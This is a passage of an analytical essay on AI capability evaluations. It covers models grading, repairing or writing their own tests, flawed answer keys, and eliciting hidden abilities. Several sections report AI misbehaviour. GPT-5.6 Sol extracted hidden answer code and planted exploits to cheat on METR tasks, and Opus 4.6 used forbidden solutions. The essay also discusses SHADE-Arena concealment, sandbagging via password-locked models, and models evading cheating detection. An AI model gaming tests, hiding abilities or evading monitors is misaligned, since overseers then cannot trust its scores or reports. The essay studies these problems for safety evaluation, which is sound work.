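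One advantage of grading a model with an older one is that the newer model can't have shaped the older one's training. But older models often shape the training of their successors. Anthropic trained Opus 4.6 partly on transcripts from earlier models and partly with rewards from language-model judges on ordinary tasks. Anthropic says it did not train the model directly to look good to its automated monitors. Even so, a successor may inherit its predecessors' mistakes, and the older model is unlikely to notice a mistake it would make itself. Evaluators should therefore treat the two models as related and base any trust in the older one on other evidence.

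The reverse problem arises when a model writes a test and a program scores it. The program can check whether an output meets the condition in its code, but not whether that condition is the right one or whether anyone could meet it. In the image-program example, the model that wrote the task never ran its own exploit, so its judgement was the only reason to believe the task was solvable. Such a test is epistemically circular despite its exact scores. If the subject wrote the test, there is also a causal problem, because it could choose tasks it would fail.

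### Opus 4.6 repairs its own tests

Anthropic's disclosure about Opus 4.6 concerns causal circularity. Anthropic wrote in the model's February 2026 system card that its staff had used the model extensively, through the coding tool Claude Code, to debug its own evaluation infrastructure, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. The company identified the risk that a misaligned model, one with harmful goals its developers did not intend, could influence the systems that measure its abilities. It thought the risk was not significant in this case because models trained by its standard methods were unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of their own, and it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. It also warned that the problem could grow as models improved and schedules stayed tight, because teams might accept code changes they did not fully understand. It said it was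 monitoring the risk and developing mitigations.

The reason from standard training has some independent support. Opus 4.5, a similar model, had been in wide use without significant warning signs, and that evidence did not depend on the software that Opus 4.6 repaired. Anthropic acknowledged that the argument requires experience with a similar model that is not much weaker, so it cannot cover every future model. METR's reviewers agreed with the claim but thought the changes between the two models might be too large for Opus 4.5's behaviour to give strong assurance about Opus 4.6.

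Other support for the same reason came from a Claude model, Opus 4.5. Anthropic gave it the code for the company's training environments and asked it to rate, from 0 to 100, how far each might encourage power-seeking or attempts to influence the wider world. It rated none above 18. According to METR, the scan failed to run on 4% of the environments, and people did a basic check of those. Later events also weakened the argument from standard training. In the September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from very low to low, citing uncertainty after incidents in cyber evaluations.

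Finding no bad goals is informative only to the extent that the search could have detected them. Anthropic argued, partly from the model's measured capabilities, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals. In SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model must secretly complete a side task while appearing to do only its main one, Opus 4.6 succeeded 18% of the time when monitors could see its reasoning. Relying on such measurements makes Anthropic's argument partly circular. The company trusted its measurements partly because it had found no hidden goals, and it trusted that search partly because the model seemed unable to hide them, a judgment that relied partly on measurements.

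The reasoning isn't entirely circular, because Anthropic also relied on the model's training, its predecessors and audits by people. But METR was "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 could not hide its goals, the only one of the report's four main claims that it did not endorse. Its reviewers thought the model could probably recognise artificial test scenarios. They also learned from Anthropic that the SHADE-Arena experiments had methodological problems and that the model's true score was probably lower. This slightly eased their worry about concealment but made them slightly more inclined to expect unnoticed problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

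A larger gap is that both of Anthropic's reasons concern the model's goals, but a model can also break software by accident. Anthropic's report lists occasional mistakes by Opus 4.6, often in coding work, that include faulty date arithmetic, ignoring available tools and accidentally deleting files. A well-meant repair could make a test machine time out too early and produce incorrect scores of zero, even if the model is loyal. Opus 4.6 also sometimes takes shortcuts. METR found 19 runs in which it cheated on software tasks, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although the detection methods differed. A model that takes shortcuts might remove an error message without fixing the underlying fault.

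Honest mistakes should be easier to find than sabotage. Evaluators could rerun a sample of tests on the software from before each repair and investigate any change in the scores. Anthropic requires people to review code before it enters the company's shared codebases, and Claude also reviews it but cannot block a change. However, Anthropic's disclosure did not describe any check of these repairs.

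Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, objected that most of the system card was Claude evaluating Claude with minimal or no human supervision. He agreed with the decision to release the model but thought Anthropic's formal process had broken down. His description of the testing is too sweeping, because Anthropic's conclusion about biological weapons drew on a trial with human participants. The participants' protocols still contained errors serious enough to make them unworkable. The company also reported spending tens of hours reading transcripts by hand to check its model graders in key settings. It chose a substantial minority of them at random or by other methods that did not use the graders' scores, and it found few important misses. But its staff read only a handful of transcripts from SHADE-Arena, one of the tests of concealment, so the check was weak there.

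Mowshowitz also quoted Peter Wildeford, a forecaster and AI policy researcher, who praised Anthropic for the disclosure but argued that transparency is no substitute for oversight. Wildeford wanted independent evaluators with real authority. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the AI governance researcher who made the remark about homework, didn't expect Opus 4.6 to be dangerous. He was troubled that testing was becoming less rigorous as the stakes rose, and he warned against punishing only the most transparent company. Independent evaluators who run their own software would remove this causal route, but not every dependence on the developer. For example, Anthropic could veto publication of METR's review, although METR reported that the company used its editorial control only to have one minor point reworded.

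Anthropic's survey of 16 employees could have served as a check on the repaired software, because the software did not process the answers. METR's review shows that the unanimous result was weaker than it looked. Three employees first said that the model was likely to be able to replace an entry-level researcher, and two said that it already could. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up, and METR thought the follow-up might have put them under pressure. METR added that it would have been less confident in its overall conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. Anthropic did not have that evidence when it decided to release the model.

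### When the result depends on how testers count cheating

A model being tested can also distort its score without being asked to work on the software. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that it had tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. METR based its estimate on more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

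METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected a higher rate of cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In another, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. The estimate of Sol's ability depended on how METR treated the cheating runs.

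| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given; beyond the suite's reliable range |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Under the standard method, Sol was roughly level with Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer. None of the three rules measures what Sol would have done if it had been unable to cheat. Counting the runs as failures assumes the model couldn't solve those tasks honestly, though it may just have found a quicker way. Counting them as successes credits it with days of engineering when it had found a hidden file instead. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, which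 is why the interval for that estimate is so wide.

When a low score is used as evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability, METR's standard method of counting cheating runs as failures errs in the dangerous direction, because every cheating run makes the model look safer. The method makes sense if the aim is to avoid rewarding a model for breaking the rules. For an inability argument, the only real remedy is to close the loopholes and run the tasks again, since no scoring rule can show how the model would have done without cheating.

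METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It therefore did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research. Sol could not have influenced the long-term trend, but the trend can only indicate what an ordinary new model should be able to do, and a capability test is also supposed to detect a model that isn't ordinary.

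The two lower estimates also depend on METR detecting the cheating. Any run in which Sol cheated undetected counts as an honest success, even under the standard method. METR wrote that it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because they might have learned to evade detection. If a model did evade detection, the three ways of counting would give nearly the same number, but their agreement would not be evidence that the number was right.

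## Tests and answer keys written by models

Closing a loophole in a task and rerunning it only helps if the task is otherwise sound, and researchers increasingly have models write the tasks. The practice started with questions about behaviour. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic had language models write large sets of questions about other models' stated opinions and goals. The answer key for such a question only records which reply expresses the trait, so the model writing it doesn't have to solve anything. Writing a capability task is harder because a person or model has to know a correct answer.

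### From a threat description to a task

A system that generates capability tasks usually starts from a prompt that describes the threat and includes a few existing tasks as examples. One model, the designer, writes candidates in the same style. Other models or programs discard any that look faulty or too easy. Each remaining task needs an answer key, and the evaluators need an estimate of its difficulty to interpret failures.

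For *EvoProbe*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026) showed eight models sample hacking tasks from Cybench and asked for new ones in six categories, including cryptography and attacks on websites. Each candidate came with instructions, files for an isolated machine, a scoring script and a solution script. Software started the machine and ran the solution to confirm that the scoring worked. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview then tried the tasks, and the researchers threw out any on which it got full marks. Finally, several agents looked for shortcuts and unsolvable steps, and people checked those findings and decided which tasks to keep. They kept 66 of the 169 candidates (39%), but this rate doesn't measure quality because the plan was to keep one task per category from each model in each round.

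Direct checks by people give a better idea of quality. In *Adaptation of Computer Use Agents to New Software with User Manuals* (2026), researchers inspected 150 model-written tasks for office programs and judged 93.3% useful but only 84.0% feasible. Most of the 24 infeasible tasks had ambiguous instructions or lacked a required file. In a capability test, all 24 would have counted as failures by the model being tested.

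In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo recreate two human-written reading tests, one about negation and one about quantities. After several rounds of rewriting the prompt and adding filters, 72.8% of the negation questions and 88.7% of the quantity questions followed the original guidelines. The final prompt for quantities had scored 16 out of 16 in a trial. A model that follows the guidelines 88.7% of the time will get a perfect score on 16 questions about 15% of the time (0.887¹⁶), so a short trial can easily overstate its accuracy.

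Pass rates near 100% often come from easier checks. For *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a test of whether AI agents behave safely, two annotators passed model-written scenarios in 95.9% of their judgements. They rated realism, labelling and tool design, and a scenario can do well on all three even if its right answer isn't difficult. None of these figures comes from hazardous biology, where a checker would need rare expertise to notice that a task was impossible.

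### Routes to harm that never become tasks

The gaps that worried Balesni and colleagues can also arise when a model writes the tasks, because it covers only the routes to harm that its prompt describes or that it generates on its own. Suppose an attacker could reach a goal in five ways and the model's tasks cover only four. It writes 50 tasks for each of the four, and the model being tested fails all 200. Another 200 tasks of the same kinds would make the result for those four routes more precise, but the evaluators still wouldn't learn whether the tested model could use the fifth.

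*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists this among the assumptions that developers should have to state and defend. Barnett and Thiergart thought a developer might be able to defend it for human attackers if the evaluators understood the possible attacks as well as the attackers did. They saw no practical way to defend it for an AI system acting on its own, which might notice routes that people miss. Their companion paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), gives the example of a language model also trained on genomic data, which might spot biological threats that humans overlook.

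That example also gives the best argument for using a model to design tests. A copy of the model being tested has learned from the same data, so it may think of the same strange routes that model might try, although this similarity also makes it a poor judge of that model's answers.

Generation methods often make little use of this possibility because they start from existing tests. EvoProbe's designers worked from Cybench examples in both rounds. In the second round they also received summaries of where earlier subjects had got stuck, which concentrated the new tasks on known weak points. Those summaries could not include an attack outside the six categories.

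A large number of tasks can also exaggerate coverage. For *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025), models wrote 50 misuse scenarios and 20 variants of each, so the 1,000 drafts covered only 50 scenarios. The researchers also adapted attacks from security blogs and public reports, which added ideas that didn't come from the models. They kept 104 tasks from the two sources combined, with about one hour of human work per task.

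Refusals may also leave gaps in the tests. Guo and colleagues excluded GPT-5.6 Sol and some other models because they often refused security tasks in trial runs. A model trained to avoid harmful requests may refuse to write the most dangerous tasks, or may write milder ones without disclosing it.

### Tasks at the wrong level

A model that has to know the answers to the test it writes will tend to ask questions it can answer. In the reading experiment, researchers in the field generally judged that the model's edits followed the guidelines better than human edits did. But models scored lower on the human-written versions, and their rankings differed between the two versions. Gill and colleagues concluded that the main problem was difficulty, since most of the generated material was valid.

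Failing an easy task is stronger evidence of inability than failing a hard one, so an easy test is not dangerous in itself. But capable models soon score at or near the maximum on easy tests, and developers then have to rely on other evidence, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.6.

A wrong estimate of difficulty is more dangerous. *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments* (2025) reports that GPT-4o wrote 385 programming problems under instructions to make them hard, then labelled 384 of them medium. It also labelled as easy most of the real hard problems from LeetCode, a practice site for programmers. Evaluators who trusted those labels would conclude that the model being tested lacked basic skills when it had failed problems that trouble good programmers. Newer models may rate difficulty better than GPT-4o, but evaluators would need to compare their labels with how people perform before relying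 on them.

Designers can sometimes write tasks they could not solve themselves. For example, a designer can quickly multiply two large prime numbers and ask for the factors, knowing the answer even though recovering it from the product can be practically impossible. A designer can similarly hide a secret behind a planted software flaw. Patel, Reddy and Bahdanau (2025), in *How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation*, had models assemble hard problems from simpler parts, checking each step separately. The leading models of the time scored only 40–60% on these problems, which covered questions about documents, programming and mathematics.

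EvoProbe also produced harder tasks in its second round. All eight models tested scored lower, and their average score fell by 11.8%. The share of model-task pairs solved on all three attempts fell from 10.42% to 6.25%, or from 15 to 9 of 144. The sample is small, but the fall in every model's score suggests that the feedback made a difference.

A low score is ambiguous, though, because models fail broken tasks as well as hard ones. Suppose a designer writes 100 tasks, of which 10 are impossible, and a filtering model solves 60 of the 90 sound ones. If the evaluators drop the solved tasks, 10 of the remaining 40 are impossible, so the share of broken tasks rises from 10% to 25%. A stronger filtering model that solved 80 would raise it to 50%. The solution scripts and human review in EvoProbe protect against this.

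Testing two models of different strength helps a little in checking whether generated tasks are sound. In *SCALECUA* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about half of two sets of 150 generated computer tasks, while a small Qwen model solved 12.6% of one and 14.0% of the other. The gap shows that many of the tasks were sound and that skill mattered, but it can't show how many of the tasks Sonnet failed were impossible.

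### When the key is wrong

If a test of 100 tasks has 15 wrong answer keys, a subject that solves every task correctly scores only 85, because its answers to those 15 tasks are marked wrong. A weaker subject that makes the same 15 mistakes as the designer gets credit for them, so it also scores 85 if it solves 70 of the other 85 tasks. If its successor solves 80 of those 85 and no longer makes the designer's mistakes, the score falls to 80 even though the model has improved.

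| Subject | Marks on 85 sound tasks | Marks on 15 tasks with wrong keys | Score | Tasks truly solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves everything | 85 | 0 | 85 | 100 |
| Weaker, repeats the designer's mistakes | 70 | 15 | 85 | 70 |
| Its successor, knows better | 80 | 0 | 80 | 95 |

A model's expected score is (1 − w)a + wm, where w is the share of wrong keys, a is the model's accuracy on tasks with correct keys, and m is how often its answer matches the key when the key is wrong. If the model never matches a wrong key, m is zero and its score can't exceed 1 − w. So if more than 10% of the keys are wrong, even a perfect model can't reach a danger threshold of 90%. According to *Jais 3* (2026), wrong keys limit the achievable score on ArabicMMLU, a general knowledge test in Arabic, to about 96%.

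The value of m tends to be higher when the designer and the subject are related models. But if the test is used to argue that the subject lacks a capability, the greater danger is a subject more capable than the designer, because its correct answers can be marked wrong.

When an answer key is a program, evaluators can test it before they use it. In *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), four different models write the parts of each computer task. Ordinary software then runs the scoring program on the starting state, a successful result and deliberately spoiled results, such as one with a missing step. The program should accept only the successful result. If any check fails, a model rewrites the program. These checks catch scoring that is plainly too strict or too lax, but they don't guarantee that the program will accept a correct solution that none of the models accounted for.

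### Human-written tests fail too

People also write faulty tests, often at rates as high as those reported for models. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real bug reports. The model being tested solves a problem if its fix passes tests it can't see. OpenAI chose the 500 from 1,699 candidates in 2024, and three experts reviewed each one.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported faults in at least 59.4% of the 138 problems the company audited. The company chose problems that its model o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers then reviewed each one, and another team rechecked anything an engineer flagged. The faults found affect about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set of 500, and any faults among the other 362 would add to that.

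In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a working repair that used another name failed. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. The original human repair passed in each case, so running a known solution, as the EvoProbe pipeline does, wouldn't have exposed the fault.

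Some models passed these flawed tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one task, it recalled the software's release notes and the unstated parameter that the tests required. It passed because it remembered that parameter, and a more skilled model without that memory would have failed.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too, this time using models much more. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter picked out 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents that could run the code investigated these, and a researcher made the final judgement, classing 200 as broken. Five engineers separately reviewed each of the 286 tasks and classed 249 as broken. The two reviews disagreed most over tests that let incomplete work pass. This was the fault the engineers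 named most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. Because the engineers saw only the tasks the filter had picked, their count leaves out any broken tasks it missed. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

Models also helped to find the errors in FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs it, first estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty, according to its *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. On May 11, 2026, Epoch AI reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and promised a thorough human review. It released the corrected version in June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers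 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones across the whole set, together 42% of the original 350. Scores rose across the board, but the ranking of models stayed similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

An inability argument depends on how high a model scores, so a stable ranking does little to support it. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts corrected the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.28% to 78.66%. In three other physics benchmarks, they traced 148 of 152 audited failures to the benchmark or its grader and the other four to the model. If these had been tests of a dangerous ability, the original scores would have made the models look much safer than they were.

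These rates show that careful human review leaves many errors behind, some of which models can find. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes an automated audit that found 12 defects in a science benchmark that people had already reviewed, and the benchmark's authors confirmed all 12. For the mathematics questions in *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), requiring the human authors to write out a full solution exposed several mistakes, and many authors revised their questions after seeing how models answered. The rates don't show whether people or models write better tests, because the researchers defined faults differently and the human-written tests were mostly much harder. SWE-bench also reuses tests that programmers wrote for their own purposes.

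Audits that review only the questions models got wrong can miss faulty ones, however. *Jais 3* uses three strong models to review questions that at least one leading model got wrong, so its audit can't detect a faulty question if every leading model gives the answer in the key. In *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 audited the keys of 612 medical questions without knowing which ones models had failed. Of the 107 that all twelve tested models missed, 65 still looked faulty after a second reviewer had tried to defend the key. The auditor flagged none of the 60 questions that all twelve had solved. Those keys may be right, or Opus 5.5 may share the mistakes of the models and the key, and only a check by medical experts could show which.

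Audits check the subject's failures, so they miss cases where the subject passes by repeating an error in the answer key. This problem may be small for human-written keys, because a model has less reason to repeat a particular person's mistake. A key written by a model related to the subject is more likely to contain errors that the subject shares. These errors overstate the subject's capability, so its failures still need checking first.

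### What a stronger designer changes

A stronger designer should reduce wrong keys the most, because it makes fewer mistakes and can run and try to break its own tasks more thoroughly. OpenAI observed that better models make flaws in tests easier to detect. If the designer is at least as capable as the subject in the field being tested, the subject will less often be right where the key is wrong, and most of the remaining errors will be ones they share. If the designer is weaker, its errors will lower a strong subject's score.

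Better designer models should make harder tasks possible, but the models being tested improve too. A designer that is a copy of the model being tested will tend to write tasks near that model's level unless it works backwards from a known answer or combines smaller parts. Evaluators still need human results to establish how hard the tasks are for an attacker.

Incomplete coverage remains a problem even when a stronger model designs the tests. The stronger model will probably think of more routes, and a copy of the subject may think of some that people wouldn't. But evaluators can't tell what is missing from a list of 60 routes any better than from a list of 40. Barnett and Thiergart would require developers to publish their assumptions and justifications for outside experts to assess, except where publication would alert attackers to new threats. They would also have development halted if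 the justifications proved inadequate.

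## Drawing out a stronger model's abilities with a weaker one

Even a complete set of sound tasks will understate a model's ability if nobody knows how to get good work out of the model. When a weaker model does the eliciting, a low score may reflect the limits of either model. How serious this problem is depends on the elicitation method, since some methods only require the weaker model to recognise a better result, while others require it to know how to do the task.

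### What the elicitor has to know

In a prompt search, the elicitor writes many versions of the instructions, runs the subject on each, and keeps whichever scores best. If a program does the scoring, the elicitor doesn't have to understand the task. In the image-program example, a weak model that knows nothing about memory errors could try hundreds of prompts and keep any that produced the secret string.

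Skill still affects which prompts the elicitor thinks of. Suppose one in 1,000 of a weak elicitor's prompts would bring out the ability, and one in 50 of a stronger elicitor's. After 100 prompts, the weak elicitor has about a 10% chance of having found one that works (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰), and the stronger one has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). Until the weak elicitor finds one, all its prompts score zero, so the scores give it no reason to prefer one prompt to another. An elicitor also needs to know more when there is no exact score. Anthropic's STEM fellows, for example, had to use their own subject knowledge to get useful answers from Mythos 5.1.

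An elicitor that builds a scaffold chooses the subject's tools, its method of keeping notes and sometimes the steps it follows. Some of these choices need little expertise. Anthropic used Claude to compare results across its AI research tests and found that Opus 4.6 sometimes kept working after it had a good solution and introduced bugs late in the attempt. A weaker model could notice this in the logs and have the scaffold save every working version. Splitting an attack into steps is harder, because the elicitor has to plan the work. If it doesn't know how the attack succeeds, it may leave out a necessary step or force the subject to follow a worse plan than the subject would have made.

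Supervised fine-tuning needs worked examples from a person or model that can do the task at least some of the time. Evaluators can use published exploits for known software flaws, but there may be no examples of abilities beyond those of any available expert or model. Barnett and Thiergart use this point to argue against the hope that fine-tuning will defeat sandbagging: "We can't train on examples we don't have." According to Help Net Security, an unnamed security firm told Anthropic that every other frontier model it had tested missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos 5.2 found. Those other models could not have supplied worked examples of finding those bugs.

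In reinforcement learning, the subject attempts tasks many times, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. This needs no examples, but the reward has to be reliable, and the subject has to succeed occasionally or there will be nothing to strengthen. A program can provide the reward for cyberattack tasks. When a model grader provides it, training strengthens whatever that grader accepts as success.

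All of these methods can fail if the model being tested refuses to comply. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) found that automated red-teaming became much less successful once the target model was more capable than the attacking model. Developers can avoid much of this problem by testing versions of a model without safety training, as Anthropic did with some versions of Opus 4.6.

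### The best result is a lower bound

A model may have an ability that it doesn't show. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) say a model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across inputs that represent the task. It possesses the capability if it would do this with some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't supply the skill itself. Asking a model to translate French words like a professional is reasonable, but including a French–English dictionary in the prompt is not. The capability is hidden from testers if a suitable prompt exists but they don't know it.

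The same idea can cover scaffolds and fine-tuning as well as prompts. Let C be the highest success rate that any method available to an attacker would get from the subject. An elicitor E finds some of those methods, and the best of them achieves a success rate of B(E). The best of some methods can't be better than the best of all of them, so:

B(E) ≤ C

If a stronger elicitor S can find every method that a weaker elicitor W can find, then:

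B(W) ≤ B(S) ≤ C

The best score a weak elicitor gets from a model may be far below what the model can do. Suppose the model could solve 60% of the tasks with the right scaffold, but the weak elicitor's best prompt gets only 10%. An evaluator who sees only the 10% can't tell this model from one that could never do better.

A weak elicitor will sometimes find a method that a stronger one missed, so evaluators should keep the best result from any source. Anthropic did something similar with the versions of Opus 4.6 that it saved during training. Some did better on biology and others on cybersecurity or autonomous work, so the company based its assessment on the highest score from any version.

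Taking the highest score can also exaggerate what a model can do. If an elicitor tries 20 prompts on 50 tasks each, and the subject's true success rate is 10% with every prompt, the highest score will average about 18%, assuming the results vary independently. Evaluators can correct for this by rerunning the winning prompt on new tasks. Without this check, a stronger elicitor that also tries more prompts would seem to find more ability just because it had more chances to get a high score by luck.

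The time allowed also affects the bound, including when people do the eliciting. Anthropic had PhD-level experts write protocols for reconstructing a difficult virus with a model's help. Those using Opus 4.6 averaged a score of 0.52, while those using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 0.61. The Opus 4.6 protocols also had more critical failures, averaging 6.6 compared with 5.6. Anthropic noted that the Opus 4.6 group had three days and the Opus 4.5 group had four, which may explain some of the difference.

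Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out a model's best work, so tests can't set an upper limit on its capabilities. They allow that tests may in principle still rule out misuse by people, because evaluators then only have to be better at elicitation than the attackers. If evaluators can use every method the attackers can, their best result is at least as high as the attackers'. Evaluators may have advantages such as fine-tuning access and a version of the model without safety training, but they keep these only while the developer prevents theft of the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. The argument doesn't extend to a misaligned model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no evaluator had found.

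A weaker elicitor makes this condition harder to meet. An attacker can use the subject itself to write prompts and scaffolds for other copies of the subject. If evaluators rely only on an older model, their elicitor may be worse than the model they are about to release.

### Abilities behind a password

Researchers rarely know the full extent of a model's abilities, so it is hard to measure how much a method for drawing them out misses. Greenblatt and colleagues addressed this by deliberately hiding abilities in models. They trained each model to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. For programming, the locked model had seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the weaker one had about one billion. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password, and could judge each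 method by comparing its result with the model's performance when the password was present.

The experiment covered programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explanations of faulty code. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, possibly because a one-letter answer contains much less information and is easier to memorise. When explaining faulty code, the model never performed as well as it did with the password, probably because it could not imitate the example explanations well.

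A few examples from one subject could also unlock abilities in others. Training on one part of the mathematics problems restored performance on the rest, often even when the researchers had used a different password for each part. But training on a subject outside those used to lock the model was not very effective. Evaluators should therefore not assume that harmless examples will bring out a hazardous ability.

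Weaker teachers did worse. When the examples came from Llama 7B, a small general-purpose model that often gave wrong answers, the locked model became better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below its own performance with the password. Adding more examples did not close the gap. Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous cyber and weapons abilities after fine-tuning it on examples from an earlier version of Claude, and Greenblatt and colleagues thought their result weakened the conclusions of such tests.

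Reinforcement learning worked when the locked model began with enough skill. In one version, the model wrote 640 answers in each of 50 rounds and trained on the best 64. This recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and the explanations. It did much worse on mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a weak model that almost never found a good solution. It failed when the locked model started out producing random text.

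The number of answers also limits where evaluators can use this method. Fifty rounds of 640 answers make 32,000. A program can check that many code samples, but an expert who spent five minutes on each biology protocol would need about 2,700 hours, more than a year of full-time work. Evaluators would be under strong pressure to use a model grader instead.

These models were small and followed a simple rule for when to hide their abilities. Abilities that a model hides for other reasons may be harder to recover. In a toy task, unlocking an ability took two to four times as much data if the model had learned to hide it from the start of training rather than later. The researchers also warned that reinforcement learning might have been unusually easy, because the weak behaviour imitated the strong behaviour and so gave training something to build on. The experiments covered only abilities that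 a prompt could reveal, not gains from new tools or much longer training.

More recently, *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) found that a smaller model's worked solutions could restore a larger model's hidden performance. A weaker model can therefore be good enough to draw out a stronger one's abilities if it can do some of the tasks itself. This is difficult when the weaker model can do none of the tasks, or can't tell its good solutions from its bad ones.

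### When a student overtakes its supervisor

The locked models that overtook Llama 7B are an example of weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a stronger model trains on a weaker model's answers and ends up outperforming it. Burns and colleagues named the effect in 2023. In their experiments, a small model trained on a task, then labelled examples of it for a larger model. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how odd the result looks with a student that scores 60%, then reaches 75% after training with a supervisor that scores 70%.

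The original explanation was that the student already knows a lot and the supervisor's labels mainly bring that knowledge out. The student may also have trouble copying some of the supervisor's mistakes, since they don't fit what it has already learned. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use an older model to bring out a newer one's abilities, but in Goel and colleagues' experiment, some of the student's ability still wasn't brought out.

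They used four supervisors with 1 to 3 billion parameters and three students with 7 to 9 billion, and trained every pair on 15 language tasks. The table gives the average accuracy over the resulting 180 training runs.

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct answers | 86.3% |
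| Estimated ceiling from combining the student's and supervisor's knowledge | 89.2% |

Training on the supervisor's labels gave the student about two-thirds of the improvement it got from training on correct answers (7.4 points out of 11.2). Evaluators who had only the supervisor would therefore underestimate the student by nearly four points on average. The loss was larger on the questions that matter most here, which the supervisor got wrong but the student could answer after training on correct answers. The student trained on the supervisor's labels got only 71.9% of those right.

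The supervisors also needed correct answers for their own training. They were smaller than the students but started out more accurate because they had already learned the task. In a dangerous-capability test, an older model may be both smaller than the model being tested and worse at the task, and there may be few correct answers to train it on.

Goel and colleagues also measured how similar each student was to its supervisor, based on how often the two models made the same mistakes. Students gained more on tasks where they differed more from the supervisor. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. It weakened to −0.35 after the researchers allowed for the difference in accuracy between the two models, which suggests that differences in skill account for much of the original correlation. The weaker correlation was still statistically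 significant.

Part of the gain came from knowledge that the supervisor had and the student lacked. The student trained by the supervisor correctly answered 42.2% of the questions that the supervisor got right but the student got wrong when trained on correct answers instead. Whether this counts as elicitation depends on the purpose of the test. Strictly, it doesn't, because the supervisor was teaching the student something new. But an attacker who can fine-tune a model wouldn't care about the distinction, so a safety case for a model whose weights are public should count gains from both elicitation and teaching.

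These results are a reason to consider an elicitor from a different developer, even one somewhat weaker than the subject's immediate predecessor, because the predecessor is more likely to share the subject's mistakes. The evidence is limited, since the models were tiny by current standards and the tasks had a fixed set of possible answers. Goel and colleagues also note that they found a correlation and did not show that making a supervisor less similar would cause larger gains.

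### A scaffold that doubled a score

Scaffolds can make a bigger difference than any of these training methods, and stronger models don't always need less help from them. One of Anthropic's AI research tests asks a model to speed up a kernel, a small program that does the heavy calculation in machine learning. Anthropic estimates that a 200-fold speedup takes a human expert about 8 hours and a 300-fold speedup about 40 hours. With Anthropic's standard scaffold, Opus 4.6's best result was a 190-fold speedup, or less than 8 hours of expert work by that estimate. With an experimental scaffold, its best was 427-fold, or more than 40 hours.

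Anthropic concluded that current tools kept the model from using some of its ability. It called the case for ruling out its next AI research threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model". The best of many attempts is an optimistic measure, though. Anthropic also found that Opus 4.6 had used forbidden solutions in two parts of a kernel test. Even so, the standard result of 190 greatly underestimated what the model could do.

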